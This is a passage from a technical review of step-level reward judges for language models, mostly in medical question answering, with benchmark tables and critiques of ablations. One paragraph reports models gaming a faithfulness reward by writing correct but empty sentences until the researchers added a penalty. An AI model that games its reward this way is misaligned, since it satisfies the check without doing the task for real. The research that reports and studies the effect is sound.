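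This rules out most of the search procedures used for text. A beam of four would need four copies of the website, each with its own cart and account, and tree search would have to restore an earlier state whenever it returned to a branch it had left. Researchers can reset a simulated website, but users can't reset a live one, such as an airline's. On a live site, the agent can compare candidates for the next action, execute one and continue from the result, which amounts to greedy search. It can branch more freely while it is only reading pages, if reading them changes nothing on the site.

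Choosing the best of five also means the agent always acts, even if all five candidates are bad. It would help to set a minimum score below which the agent stops and asks the user. For purchases, deletions and messages, a developer could require confirmation whatever the score. Kim, Chae and colleagues likewise recommend permission controls and human oversight.

Where actions are harmless, a judge can test them instead of predicting their effects. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) presents a judge for data analysis that runs its own checks on intermediate results. It looks for silent errors, in which code runs normally but gives a wrong result, as when a program averages patients' ages and counts 999, the placeholder for "unknown", as a real age. The judge also separates mistakes the agent can still correct from those it can't, because other judges had penalised useful trial and error.

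### Testing judges of tool use

*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges can recognise the right action when an agent uses software tools. Each of the 984 cases contains the task history, descriptions of the tools, a correct action and a plausible wrong one.

The cases come from four existing benchmarks, and the wrong actions come from two procedures. In the first, a model sees a correct history and proposes the next action, which becomes the wrong option if it differs in substance from the reference. This isolates single mistakes. In the second, an agent attempts the whole task, and a language model finds the first error in each failed attempt and writes a correction. Three strong models then vote on whether the supposedly correct action is better, and humans check some of the disputed cases. In a sample of 100 cases, the vote agreed with human judgement 96% of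 the time.

In one case, a user wants to copy some files into a backup folder. The wrong action gives the copy command full file paths. This would work on many computers, but this tool accepts only names in the current folder, so the agent must change folders first. A judge that checks only whether the action suits the request would approve the mistake. A planning model of the tool would catch it, because the command's precondition doesn't hold.

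The results depend strongly on one of the four sources, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). Guessing between two actions would give about 50%.

| Judge | BFCL cases | Average of the other three sources | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44.1% | 84.5% | 74.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 45.9% | 84.8% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, without special training | 30.1% | 55.8% | 49.4% |
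| Web-Shepherd, 8 billion weights | 37.5% | 53.1% | 49.2% |
| Math-Shepherd | 53.0% | 50.2% | 50.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained for tools by reinforcement learning | 86.4% | 76.0% | 78.6% |

Judges trained for mathematics or web browsing did little better than guessing. The specialised judge had the highest overall average, and Li, Yao and colleagues conclude that tool-specific training is crucial. However, its lead comes entirely from BFCL, which supplied some of the judge's training cases. The large general models were clearly better on the other sources. Their below-chance scores on BFCL are odd, especially since GPT-5 was one of the three models that vetted the labels. Either the right answers on BFCL depend on conventions a judge must learn from examples, or some of the labels are wrong.

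The training transferred to some extent. The specialised judge scored 84.7% and 73.3% on the two sources it had not seen in training, up from 63.5% and 66.2% before training. Supervised training on the correct choices, without reinforcement learning, lowered the score on the first source to 38.1%.

Judges with higher benchmark scores also improved search more when they chose among eight samples on two of the four sources. Judges that scored below 50% often made the agent perform worse than it did without a judge. Both sources also supplied benchmark cases, so these results don't show how well the scores predict performance with unfamiliar tools.

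### What each kind of evidence covers

| Evidence | What it can check | What it misses | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved text | Claims that some document covers | Facts outside the corpus | Whoever curates the corpus |
| Decision rules | Whether a verdict follows from recorded answers | False answers, and questions that the guideline omits | The guideline's publisher, and programmers who encode each revision |
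| Calculation tools | Claims that convert into a query | Errors in setting up the problem | The tool's supplier, and the developer of the conversion |
| Planning models | Whether an action is allowed in a given state | Whether the action is useful | Whoever describes the domain, again after each software change |
| Checklists | Progress on a user's request | Invented items, and harm that no item mentions | A model writes each list, but developers must retrain it as websites change |

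Exact rules can reject correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that hand-written rules for comparing answers handle units poorly, so they may fail to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes". *VerifyBench* (2025) reports that rules are brittle when the wording varies, while large general models accept more varied wording but also more wrong answers. According to *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), a strong model-based checker matters most when the answers are hard to verify.

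A rule can also accept poor work because it covers only part of what makes the work good. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, a 2026 study, trained small models using a learned faithfulness check, with a reward of 1 for each sentence faithful to the source text and −1 for any other. The models began to write sentences that were correct but added nothing, and the researchers had to introduce a penalty for them. A search over a frozen policy's candidates could similarly prefer a step that repeats the patient's age to one that proposes a diagnosis and might be wrong. A trial can also satisfy every rule about randomisation and still compare a new drug with too low a dose of the old one.

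Many clinical decisions have no exact rule. *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about evidence-based decisions in general, and its verifier instead uses guidelines and drug labels to check whether a proposed change to a case is plausible. A step judge could combine both kinds of check by using exact rules as a veto. A program would give zero reward to any step that recommends more than the maximum dose on the label, and a judge with retrieved passages would score the remaining steps on whether the drug suits the patient.

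## Training a model to judge steps, and testing its judgements

Outside formal planning and fixed decision rules, the judge is usually a language model trained on traces in which every step is labelled 1 for right or 0 for wrong. The labels can come from experts, sampled continuations or a larger model. Each source introduces its own kind of error, which the judge also learns.

### Where the labels come from

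Human raters are the most direct source of step labels, but rating medical steps requires medical training, which makes the labels even more expensive than in mathematics.

Monte Carlo labelling needs only the correct answer to the question, a*. For each step sᵢ, a model writes N continuations of the partial trace that ends there, and a program compares their answers a₁, …, a_N with a*. The label can be hard or soft:

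hard label: yᵢ = 1 if at least one aⱼ = a*, otherwise 0

soft label: yᵢ = (number of answers equal to a*) / N

If two of eight continuations succeed, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.25. Both labels estimate value, so they mislabel true steps from which a particular policy rarely reaches the right answer. In the amniotic fluid example, the policy had a 20% chance of reaching the right answer after the true sentence that much of the fluid is fetal urine. The chance that all eight continuations fail is therefore 0.8⁸, or about 17%, and when they do, the hard label marks the true sentence as wrong.

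Yun and colleagues describe a real reasoning trace for an exam question about a patient with suspected Graves' disease, a thyroid disorder that can affect the eyes. The first two steps correctly linked the symptoms to the thyroid. The fifth step attributed the eye symptoms to an overactive sympathetic nervous system instead of an autoimmune reaction, and the trace ended in the wrong option. Monte Carlo labelling gave the first two steps low scores because of the wrong answer that followed.

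A false step can also get a good label if the policy recovers from it. To reduce this error, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *MedS3*, look at how each step changes the value. They estimate the value vᵢ by having the policy answer several times directly after step i, and penalise a drop that the next step doesn't repair:

yᵢ = ⌈vᵢ − max(0, vᵢ₋₁ − vᵢ₊₁)⌉ if vᵢ < vᵢ₋₁, otherwise ⌈vᵢ⌉

The brackets mean rounding up, and a result of zero or less counts as wrong. Suppose the value is 0.8 before a step, 0.3 after it and 0.2 after the next one. The ordinary hard label would probably be 1, since some continuations succeed. The adjusted figure is 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3, so the new label is 0. If the next step brings the value back to 0.8, the label stays 1. The rule catches more false steps, but it also marks true steps as wrong when they lead the policy to wrong answers. For example, the sentence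 about fetal urine counts as wrong if it lowers the value from 0.40 to 0.20 and the next step lowers it to 0.05.

A large teacher model can instead assess the step itself. *SCAN* (2025) describes this as distilling a large model's ability to detect errors into a small judge. The teacher can read retrieved documents and the correct answer, which the judge won't have later.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared the three sources by training similar seven-billion-weight judges on each. They tested the judges on ProcessBench, where a judge must find the first error in a solution or report that there is none. The score is the harmonic mean of the judge's accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on faultless ones, so it is low if either is low. They also used each judge to pick the best of eight solutions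 to each problem in seven problem sets.

| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench score | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Teacher model, 72 billion weights | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human raters | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The judge trained on human labels was the best at detecting errors, with less than a third of the data, but the ranking reversed on best-of-8, where majority voting beat all three judges with 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to solutions that reach the right answer through a flawed step. A strict judge rejects these solutions and may lose a correct answer that a lenient judge would be credited for accepting. The differences in the last column are small, so the main lesson is that best-of-N accuracy is a poor measure of whether a judge can find errors.

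The researchers improved the labels by keeping only the samples on which the Monte Carlo labels and the teacher's labels agreed about where the error was, about 40% of the total. A judge trained on these did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the teacher's labels. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, also reports that such filtering makes automatic labels more reliable. With filtered data, hard labels clearly beat soft ones, and the best rule was to call a step wrong only if all eight continuations failed. Jiang and colleagues reject that rule for medicine because it allows false steps in successful traces.

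The labels for steps after the first error depend on a convention. Zhang and colleagues delete these steps from the training data, and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* avoids the problem by having the judge predict only the position of the first error. Neither method trains the judge on traces that recover from a mistake, which could matter in a search that keeps imperfect traces.

### From labels to rewards

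Med-PRM computes its reward from two raw scores, or logits, just as the judge in Process Reward Agents does, with the tokens "+" and "−" in place of 1 and 0. This two-token softmax depends only on the difference between the logits:

r = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ℓ₊ − ℓ₋)))

A difference of 0 gives a reward of 0.5, a difference of 2 gives 0.88, and a difference of −2 gives 0.12.

Training adjusts the judge's weights to lower the cross-entropy between its rewards and the labels, summed over the steps:

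L = −Σᵢ [yᵢ log rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − rᵢ)]

For a step labelled 0, a reward of 0.08 adds 0.08 to the loss, while a reward of 0.90 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes change the weights most.

If the labels mark 70% of a group of steps as right and the judge can't distinguish those steps, its loss is lowest when it scores each of them 0.7. The reward therefore estimates how likely the labeller is to approve a step, which matches the probability that the step is correct only when the labeller is reliable.

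### Med-PRM and its labels

Yun and colleagues trained Med-PRM on the 10,178 training questions of MedQA and 500 questions from each of three other medical datasets. A policy generated 16 traces per question. The researchers dropped traces with fewer than three or more than nine steps, and limited the number of correct traces so that the judge would train on enough incorrect ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash then labelled each step, using a prompt that included the documents and the correct answer.

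The labelling cost less than 20 dollars according to the paper's introduction, and approximately 20 according to its appendix. This covers only the calls to Gemini, not the computers for retrieval and training. The training data for UltraMedical, a medical policy model, cost about 20,000 dollars. The judge is a Llama model with eight billion weights, small enough to fine-tune on one data-centre processor.

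To check the labels, two senior medical students marked 180 steps and a physician with four years of experience settled their disagreements. The steps came from six questions, three that the policy answered correctly more than 10% of the time and three that it almost always got wrong. The correlations between automatic and human labels were:

| Labelling method | Easier questions | Harder questions |
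|---|---|---|
| Teacher with documents and answer | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Monte Carlo, soft | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Monte Carlo, hard | 0.70 | 0.31 |

Monte Carlo labels do badly on the harder questions because, as in the Graves' case, when a policy rarely finds the right answer, even its sound steps mostly lead to wrong answers. The sample is very small, though, and steps from the same trace are not independent. The correlations also describe the teacher's labels on training questions, so they don't show how closely the finished judge, which never sees the answer, agrees with doctors.

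In a comparison across seven medical benchmarks, each judge selected among 64 traces written by Llama-3.1-8B. The weighted vote adds up the rewards of all traces that give the same answer.

| Judge | Best-of-64 | Reward-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, soft labels | 69.0% | 71.0% |
| Monte Carlo, hard labels | 67.5% | 70.6% |
| MedS3 | 68.8% | 70.9% |
| Med-PRM | 72.4% | 72.7% |

Majority voting without a judge reached 70.0%, and only Med-PRM beat that by choosing a single trace. A version trained on the teacher's labels without retrieved documents beat the Monte Carlo judges but not the full Med-PRM, which suggests that the teacher and the documents both helped. With traces from Meerkat, another medical policy of the same size, Med-PRM's weighted vote reached 80.4% on MedQA, compared with 76.0% for majority voting.

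The judge also helped on two sets of diagnostic cases without answer options, where best-of-64 beat majority voting by 4.9 points on average. Voting is harder on these cases because the same diagnosis can have several names. Gemini 2.0 Flash both labelled the training steps and graded these answers, so the judge may have learned to favour answers that Gemini marks correct.

### A teacher that knows the answer

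Process Reward Agents use a similar method with a larger teacher and a smaller judge. Sohn and colleagues had a frozen policy, Qwen3-4B, write eight traces for each of the same 10,178 MedQA questions, for a total of 81,424. For every partial trace, a program retrieved documents, and Qwen3-235B marked the last step 1 or 0. At six steps per trace, this would give nearly half a million labels. They then fine-tuned another copy of Qwen3-4B for three passes through the data to predict both these labels and the label for whether to search.

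Sohn and colleagues' training data suits online use better than Med-PRM's. They train their judge on partial traces, with documents retrieved for the step being judged, and beam search later gives it the same kind of input. Med-PRM is trained on finished traces, with one set of documents for all the steps.

Both teachers see the correct answer, but neither judge does. Knowing the answer helps a teacher find mistakes, but it can also make it judge steps with hindsight. Suppose a policy writes "Diabetes in the mother can cause excess amniotic fluid." This is true, and a doctor would consider it. A teacher that knows the answer is duodenal atresia might still mark the step 0 because it doesn't lead to that answer. Med-PRM's labelling prompt makes this more likely because it requires a 0 for any explanation that doesn't match the correct answer. Sohn and colleagues' prompt doesn't have this rule.

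A judge that isn't given the answer can reproduce hindsight labels only by guessing which option is right and favouring steps that lead to it, so its step reward is partly an outcome reward. This may help on exam questions, because the judge's guess adds a second estimate of the answer. But if the guess is wrong, the judge will penalise sound steps that lead to the right option, and a larger search will still favour steps that lead to the wrong one.

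Seeing the answer could also make a teacher too lenient. "Duodenal atresia makes the fetus produce more urine" is false, but it supports the right diagnosis, so a teacher might mark it correct unless the documents clearly contradict it. To measure both effects, a researcher could have the teacher label the same steps with and without the answer, then compare both sets of labels with those of physicians who don't know the answer.

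Miao and colleagues worry about the teacher's competence, but a judge can become more accurate than its teacher because it can average out some of the teacher's random mistakes. It will still learn the systematic ones.

### Planting errors in clinical notes

Labels don't have to depend on a teacher's judgement if a program introduces the errors. *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation*, a November 2025 conference paper, uses this method to judge notes that a language model drafts from doctor-patient conversations. A note has no single right answer, so Monte Carlo labelling would have nothing to check the continuations against.

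The researchers, several of them physicians, first defined what counts as a step. Each medical problem in the note is one step, and so is each sentence about it. They added steps for judging whether the section on each problem, and the note as a whole, is complete. Without these, a judge could score a short note that leaves out half the plan above a complete one.

Gemini Pro 1.5 then wrote wrong facts, invented details and vague statements. A program either swapped these into good notes or deleted sentences from the notes. Because the program had placed each error itself, it could label the steps without using a model. This produced 9,680 faulty notes from 1,272 conversations, and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model learned to find the errors.

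On 80 new conversations, the judge picked the error-free note over faulty versions 98.8% of the time, compared with 93.8% for Gemini Pro 1.5. A judge can therefore outperform the model that wrote the errors it was trained on. Picking which of three notes physicians preferred, where random choice would be right 33% of the time, was much harder. The judge was right in 56.2% of 80 cases and Gemini in 50.0%, a difference of five cases. The researchers chose the training set-up and the saved version of the judge by their results on these same 80 cases, so the judge's true accuracy on this task is probably lower.

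The judge chose the preferred note in 37.5% of cases when the loss covered only the tokens that mark a step right or wrong. This rose to 55.0% when the loss also covered the text of the notes, so that the judge learned to write notes as well as mark them.

In another study, versions of the judge each selected one note from 2,000 drafts, and nine physicians compared the selections. Versions that did well on both tests selected better notes. Agreement with physicians' preferences seemed to matter more than finding planted errors, possibly because a doctor might not want to use a note even if it has no errors.

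### A benchmark for medical judges

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted errors in medical reasoning on a much larger scale in *MedPRMBench*. They took questions from seven medical datasets, pairing each question with a sound reasoning trace written by experts or a language model. Models then inserted up to three of 14 types of error into a copy of each trace. In one example, the faulty trace includes an invented blood test result but still reaches the correct diagnosis, immature teratoma (a type of tumour).

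Eighty-six physicians from leading Chinese hospitals reviewed the traces, and a second physician checked nearly every review. The evaluation set has 113,910 labelled steps in total, from 6,500 questions that each have a sound trace and a faulty one. Another 6,870 questions are for training.

To measure agreement, two physicians independently marked each of 1,000 faulty traces. They agreed on 84.7% of the steps. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

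κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is 0.69, which implies a chance agreement of about 50%. This is substantial agreement, but two doctors still gave different verdicts on about one step in seven. The sample included only traces written by experts, so agreement on model-written traces is unknown. Zheng and colleagues accepted a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it, and they dropped 1,600 questions where fewer than two did. The benchmark therefore leaves out many cases where doctors and models disagree, which probably makes it easier for models.

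The main score, PRMScore, averages two F1 scores, one for detecting wrong steps and one for recognising right ones. Each F1 score combines how many such steps the judge finds with how often it is right when it reports one. Judges with similar scores can behave differently, so the table also gives the two underlying rates for faulty traces:

| Judge | PRMScore | Wrong steps caught | Right steps accepted |
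|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 75.4 | 79.0% | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, prompted | 73.7 | 82.5% | 69.1% |
| Med-PRM | 56.1 | 83.8% | 39.9% |
| Meditron3-8B, prompted | 46.8 | 9.7% | 96.4% |
| QwQ-32B, prompted | 39.0 | 85.7% | 15.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the benchmark | 86.6 | 75.7% | 95.2% |

QwQ-32B catches the most errors because it rejects almost every step. Meditron3-8B raises few false alarms, but it also rarely rejects anything. Med-PRM catches more errors than GPT-5.4 but also rejects 60% of the correct steps. The average faulty trace has about six correct steps and three wrong ones, so more than half of the steps Med-PRM rejects would be correct.

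The test may understate how useful Med-PRM is. The benchmark defines its task as a question and a trace, while Med-PRM was trained to judge steps with documents. The benchmark also counts any reward below 0.5 as a rejection, but a search only needs the rewards to rank the steps correctly. If a harsh judge gives a true step 0.4 and a false one 0.1, the search will still choose the true step.

The judge trained on the benchmark scored 11 points higher than GPT-5.4, the best of 20 prompted models. It identified the first error exactly in 89.0% of faulty traces and raised a false alarm in only 2.0% of sound ones. But the errors it was trained on came from the same procedure as those in the test, and such errors can have a recognisable style. A simple word-frequency classifier, given single steps without the question or the rest of the trace, reached a PRMScore of 67.6 on a matched selection of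 steps.

In another check, Zheng and colleagues replaced each question with an unrelated one and left the trace unchanged. The trained judge gave the same verdict on about 97% of steps. This is partly because traces often repeat the patient's findings, but a judge that compared each step with the question should still have rejected far more steps. The trained judge therefore seems to rely mostly on the trace.

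### Missing steps, doctors' corrections and transfer

The trained judge's success also varies greatly with the type of error:

| Planted error | Example | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong quantity | A dose in milligrams instead of micrograms | 97.5% |
| Invented information | A normal kidney test that nobody reported | 86.4% |
| Missed safety check | A high-dose anti-inflammatory for a patient on the blood thinner warfarin | 68.8% |
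| Wrong medical fact | Reliance on obsolete diagnostic criteria | 67.2% |
| Missing prerequisite | A scan with contrast dye without checking the kidneys | 53.4% |

Omissions are probably hard to detect because they don't leave a false sentence in the text. Detecting one requires knowing what a careful doctor would have done first. Retrieved documents might help the judge catch wrong facts. They could also help with omissions if a guideline lists the necessary checks, but the retriever would have to find that guideline from a step that doesn't mention the checks.

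Training on more examples of an error type also helps the model catch that error. Zheng and colleagues removed all training questions with missed safety checks and compared the result with removing the same number of similar questions regardless of error type. Keeping the safety examples raised the share of missed safety checks that the model caught by 20.2 percentage points. In the same comparison for missing prerequisites, the gain was 7.4 points. Keeping the examples also raised the share of sound traces with a false alarm by 1.3 to 1.6 points across the two comparisons.

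Physician review also improved the training data. Across three training runs, judges trained on reviewed data caught 76.7% of wrong steps, compared with 70.1% for judges trained on the same questions without review. The share of sound traces with a false alarm fell from 5.6% to 2.1%. PRMScore rose by only 1.7 points, which understates the drop in unnecessary warnings a doctor would see. Physicians reviewed the test labels too, so some of the gain may come from matching the reviewers' conventions.

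Transfer between medicine and mathematics was uneven. Training on only medical step labels raised Qwen3-8B's score on ProcessBench from 10.8 to 55.3. The resulting judge ranked fourth of ten, behind three of the nine trained on mathematics. The best of those scored 73.1. In the opposite direction, the best mathematics judge caught only 31.7% of the medical errors, and one trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels caught 4.7%.

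Zheng and colleagues conclude that medical training transfers to mathematics better than the reverse, but this depends on the underlying model. A Llama model with the same medical training scored 87.2 on the medical benchmark, slightly higher than Qwen3-8B, but only 25.2 on ProcessBench. Qwen may already have had the mathematical knowledge and needed only to learn how to mark steps. Mathematics training can teach a judge the same format, but not medical knowledge such as which drugs are dangerous together.

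### Finding errors and choosing answers

Zheng and colleagues tested whether their trained judge's ability to find errors also made it good at choosing between traces. They used three policies and two sets of medical questions, with 64 traces per question, and scored each trace by its lowest step reward. Best-of-64 did worse than self-consistency in five of the six settings, by as much as 5.7 points. The reward-weighted vote beat self-consistency in all six, but only by 0.24 to 1.10 points, and only the largest gain was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

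Yun and colleagues had tested Med-PRM with 64 traces from the same three policies on MedQA, also using the lowest step reward. The changes from majority voting, in percentage points, were:

| Policy | Med-PRM, best-of-64 | Med-PRM, weighted vote | Benchmark-trained judge, best-of-64 | Benchmark-trained judge, weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.1 | +3.4 | −2.0 | +1.0 |
| Meerkat-8B | +3.9 | +4.3 | −5.7 | +0.2 |
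| UltraMedical-8B | +0.8 | +4.2 | +0.8 | +1.1 |

The judge that scored 56.1 on the benchmark was clearly better at selecting answers than the one that scored 86.6, although the comparison isn't exact because each team sampled its own traces.

Several differences could explain this. Med-PRM learned from a policy's own mistakes, many of which led to wrong answers, while the other judge learned from planted errors that may leave the answer unchanged. Med-PRM also reads documents when it judges. Its teacher had access to the correct option, which may have taught Med-PRM to recognise right answers more than right steps. That would help it select among exam answers while still rejecting many sound steps. Its rewards would then be less useful to a doctor who wants to know which part of an explanation is wrong.

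## What online rewards add: the Process Reward Agents experiments

A judge that detects errors reliably may still choose the wrong answers, so developers have to test a steering method on the answers it produces. Sohn and colleagues tested Process Reward Agents on seven sets of medical questions, then varied the policy, the judge's training, its access to documents and the timing of its scores. On MedQA, the full method reached 81.9% accuracy, while the same trained judge reached at most 77.6% when it ranked finished traces.

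### One policy and seven sets of questions

The policy in the main experiments is Qwen3-4B-Instruct, frozen as its developers released it. The judge is a copy of the same model, fine-tuned on reasoning about MedQA's training questions. MedQA's test questions are therefore new to the judge but of a familiar kind. It had no training on the other six sets:

- Medbullets, clinical cases written for US board exam preparation
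- MedMCQA, from Indian medical entrance exams
- the medical part of MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects
- GPQA, graduate-level questions designed to be hard to answer with a web search
- two sets of clinical cases, from *The Lancet* and *The New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM)

In the six baselines, the policy answers directly, reasons step by step, or reasons with retrieved documents in its prompt, either once or with a vote over 64 samples. The search draws 64 candidates per step. The last column compares the search with the best baseline on each set.

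| Questions | Chain of thought, one trace | Retrieval with self-consistency | Process Reward Agents | Lead over the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 72.7% | 76.7% | 81.9% | 5.2 |
| Medbullets | 56.5% | 58.4% | 65.9% | 7.2 |
| MedMCQA | 61.1% | 64.8% | 66.2% | 1.4 |
| MMLU, medical | 83.7% | 86.2% | 86.6% | 0.4 |
| GPQA | 60.8% | 54.4% | 65.1% | 4.3 |
| Lancet | 62.4% | 61.0% | 70.9% | 7.4 |
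| NEJM | 62.7% | 66.9% | 68.0% | 1.1 |
| Average | 65.7% | 66.9% | 72.1% | 3.9 |

These figures come from the June 2026 revision of the paper. In the first version, from April, Sohn and colleagues reported 80.8% on MedQA, which differs from the revised score by about 14 of the 1,273 questions.

The method came first on all seven sets. Sohn and colleagues report an average lead of 5.2 percentage points over retrieval with self-consistency, the best baseline overall. That baseline did badly on GPQA and the Lancet cases, where the policy did better without documents. Against the best baseline on each set, the average lead is 3.9 points. This comparison is a little harsh, since nobody would know in advance which baseline would do best on each set. The leads on MMLU (0.4 points) and NEJM (1.1 points) could easily be due to chance, and the results table gives no confidence intervals.

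On GPQA, voting lowered chain-of-thought accuracy from 60.8% to 51.8%. Sohn and colleagues attribute the drop to the policy's frequent wrong or incomplete answers to these questions, which voting amplifies. For example, if 40% of the traces for a question are right but 45% agree on the same wrong option, a vote over many traces will almost never be right, while a single trace will be right 40% of the time. The beam search runs until all four of its traces contain an answer, so part of its lead on GPQA may come from finishing answers rather than from better reasoning.

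The retrieval baseline may also be weaker than it needed to be. It used the judge's retrieval settings, which keep 64 documents, a lot of text for a small model to read before answering. With a single trace, the documents lowered MedQA accuracy from 72.7% to 72.2%. A shorter, better-filtered selection might have helped more.

### Policies that the judge had not seen

Step judges often do worse on traces from models other than the one whose traces they learned from. The Process Reward Agents judge learned only from Qwen3-4B, but it also improved five other policies on MedQA, with no retraining of either model:

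| Policy | One trace | Self-consistency | Process Reward Agents | Gain over one trace | Gain over self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.0% | 75.1% | 82.3% | 15.3 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.7% | 74.8% | 81.9% | 9.2 | 7.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.0% | 66.2% | 79.1% | 23.1 | 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5% | 54.0% | 74.9% | 25.4 | 20.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36.2% | 44.0% | 61.2% | 25.0 | 17.2 |
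| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28.4% | 31.9% | 54.1% | 25.7 | 22.2 |

The gains are in percentage points. The paper's abstract gives the largest as "25.7%", but the rise from 28.4% to 54.1% is 25.7 points, a relative increase of about 90%. The last column is the fairer measure because it compares 64 samples with 64, rather than 64 with one.

The transfer is impressive, and it fits a judge trained to score correctness, which does not depend on the policy.

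For the smallest policies, though, the practical benefit is doubtful. The judge is a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, and the original Qwen3-4B scores 72.7% with a single trace. The steered policies with half a billion and one billion weights score only 54.1% and 61.2%. Even the steered Qwen2.5-3B, at 74.9%, only matches what Qwen3-4B scores with a plain vote. A developer with enough memory for the judge could get better answers by running Qwen3-4B as the policy, so steering a weaker model makes sense only if there is some other reason to use it.

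None of the six policies is clearly stronger than the model behind the judge, either. Llama-3.1-8B has twice as many weights as that model, but it is less accurate with one trace and about equal with voting. The experiments don't show whether a four-billion-weight judge would help a policy with much more medical knowledge or would reject that policy's correct steps.

Sohn and colleagues also give no retrieval baseline for the five other policies and don't test Med-PRM, the earlier medical judge, on any of them. The two methods can be compared indirectly on Llama-3.1-8B, where Process Reward Agents beat self-consistency by 7.2 points on MedQA, while Yun and colleagues gained 3.4 points with Med-PRM and a reward-weighted vote. Each team sampled its own traces, and the judges differ in size and training, so the comparison only suggests that the newer method is better.

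### Training, retrieval and timing

Sohn and colleagues ran two sets of ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a system to measure what it contributes. Both use Qwen3-4B on MedQA. Combined, they look like this:

| Judge | Documents | When the scores take effect | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, vote over 64 traces | None | No scores | 74.8% |
| None, vote over 64 traces | In the policy's prompt | No scores | 76.7% |
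| Untrained Qwen3-4B | None | Online | 74.4% |
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | For the judge | Online | 76.7% |
| Trained | None | Online | Not tested |
| Trained | For the judge | Post hoc, best of four scoring rules | 77.6% |
| Trained | For the judge | Online | 81.9% |

With an untrained judge and no documents, the policy in effect grades its own steps, and beam search does no better than voting. Adding documents raises accuracy by 2.3 points, but this only matches voting with documents in the policy's prompt.

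Training the judge adds 5.2 points to the online search, and using the trained judge online adds 4.3 points over its best post hoc result. These two effects add up to more than the total improvement over a plain vote, which is 7.1 points, because each depends on the other. The judge helps little if it is trained but used only post hoc, or used online without training. Sohn and colleagues credit training with most of the gain in one ablation and stress online control in the other, but because the effects are interdependent, it makes no sense to ask which accounts for most of the gain.

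The missing row, for a trained judge without documents, matters for the claim that evidence makes the rewards reliable. If that judge reached 81%, retrieval would add almost nothing once the judge had learned from its teacher. If it reached 77%, training would mainly have taught the judge to use documents. For a fair test, the researchers would have to train a second judge without documents, since removing them from a judge trained with them would exaggerate their importance. Accuracy generally fell as the judge searched less in the selective-search experiment, which suggests that documents do help. But the benefit could be small, since the tool-using medical verifier that Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained gained only about one point from its search tool.

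The timing comparison is more convincing because it uses the same judge with the same weights and a similar amount of judging. Scoring every step of 64 finished six-step traces takes 384 judgements, as many as the beam search needs, so extra judging can't explain the online result. The difference is about 55 questions, which is hard to attribute to chance.

Two details probably make the online advantage look larger than it is. The online search adds up step rewards, while the post hoc versions use the last, lowest, highest or average reward, so the comparison changes the scoring rule as well as the timing. The post hoc versions also return a single best trace. On MedQA, Yun and colleagues gained 0.4 to 3.4 points, depending on the policy, by adding up the scores of all traces with the same answer. If that also worked here, the online lead would shrink to about one to four points.

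A plausible reason for the remaining lead is that step-by-step selection can reach good traces too rare to appear among 64 unguided ones.

### What the equal sampling budget leaves out

The comparison with self-consistency is less fair, because the equal budget doesn't count the compute used by the judge and the retriever, which a hospital would also have to pay for.

Sohn and colleagues found that self-consistency improved little beyond eight samples, while the guided search kept improving as the budget grew, so more votes would not have closed the gap. A larger policy, or a vote among traces from several models, would be a stronger baseline for the same computation.

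The budget also leaves out training. The judge was trained using a much larger teacher model that was given the correct answers to the training questions. None of the baselines had comparable help. A control could fine-tune the policy on the same teacher's worked solutions to the same questions, then apply voting to its answers. Without that control, the effect of steering can't be separated from the effect of the extra medical training.

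### Hidden ability or borrowed knowledge

Sohn and colleagues interpret the transfer results as evidence that small models have "latent capabilities". On this view, the half-billion-weight policy can reason better than its 28.4% score suggests, and the judge helps it use that ability.

The judge's own knowledge could produce the same result. MedQA questions have four options, so guessing gives 25% accuracy, and the smallest policy scores barely above that. A policy with no medical knowledge that ended each trace with a random option would almost certainly produce every option among 64 traces. A judge that can identify the right option for 54% of questions could then raise accuracy from 25% to 54% without uncovering any ability in the policy.

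One ablation result supports this second explanation. When an untrained copy of Qwen3-4B judged Qwen3-4B without documents, accuracy was 74.4%, slightly below a plain vote. The full method's gain over voting came only after the researchers added information from outside the policy, namely documents and the teacher's labels. That information may still have helped the search find reasoning that the policy could produce but rarely did.

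Researchers could separate the two explanations by removing the policy. For each question, the judge would score four one-step traces, "The answer is A" to "The answer is D", each with the documents it retrieves, and the highest-scoring trace would give the system's answer. If this judge-only system also scored 54%, the smallest policy would have contributed little more than the list of options.

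The most informative questions would be those that the judge alone gets wrong. If the policy answers many more of these correctly with steering than without it, its reasoning steps must have helped. The experiment also needs a second control, because the judge was trained on longer traces and may be bad at scoring answers without reasoning. In this control, the judge would score fluent but uninformative steps that end in a random option, instead of the policy's reasoning.

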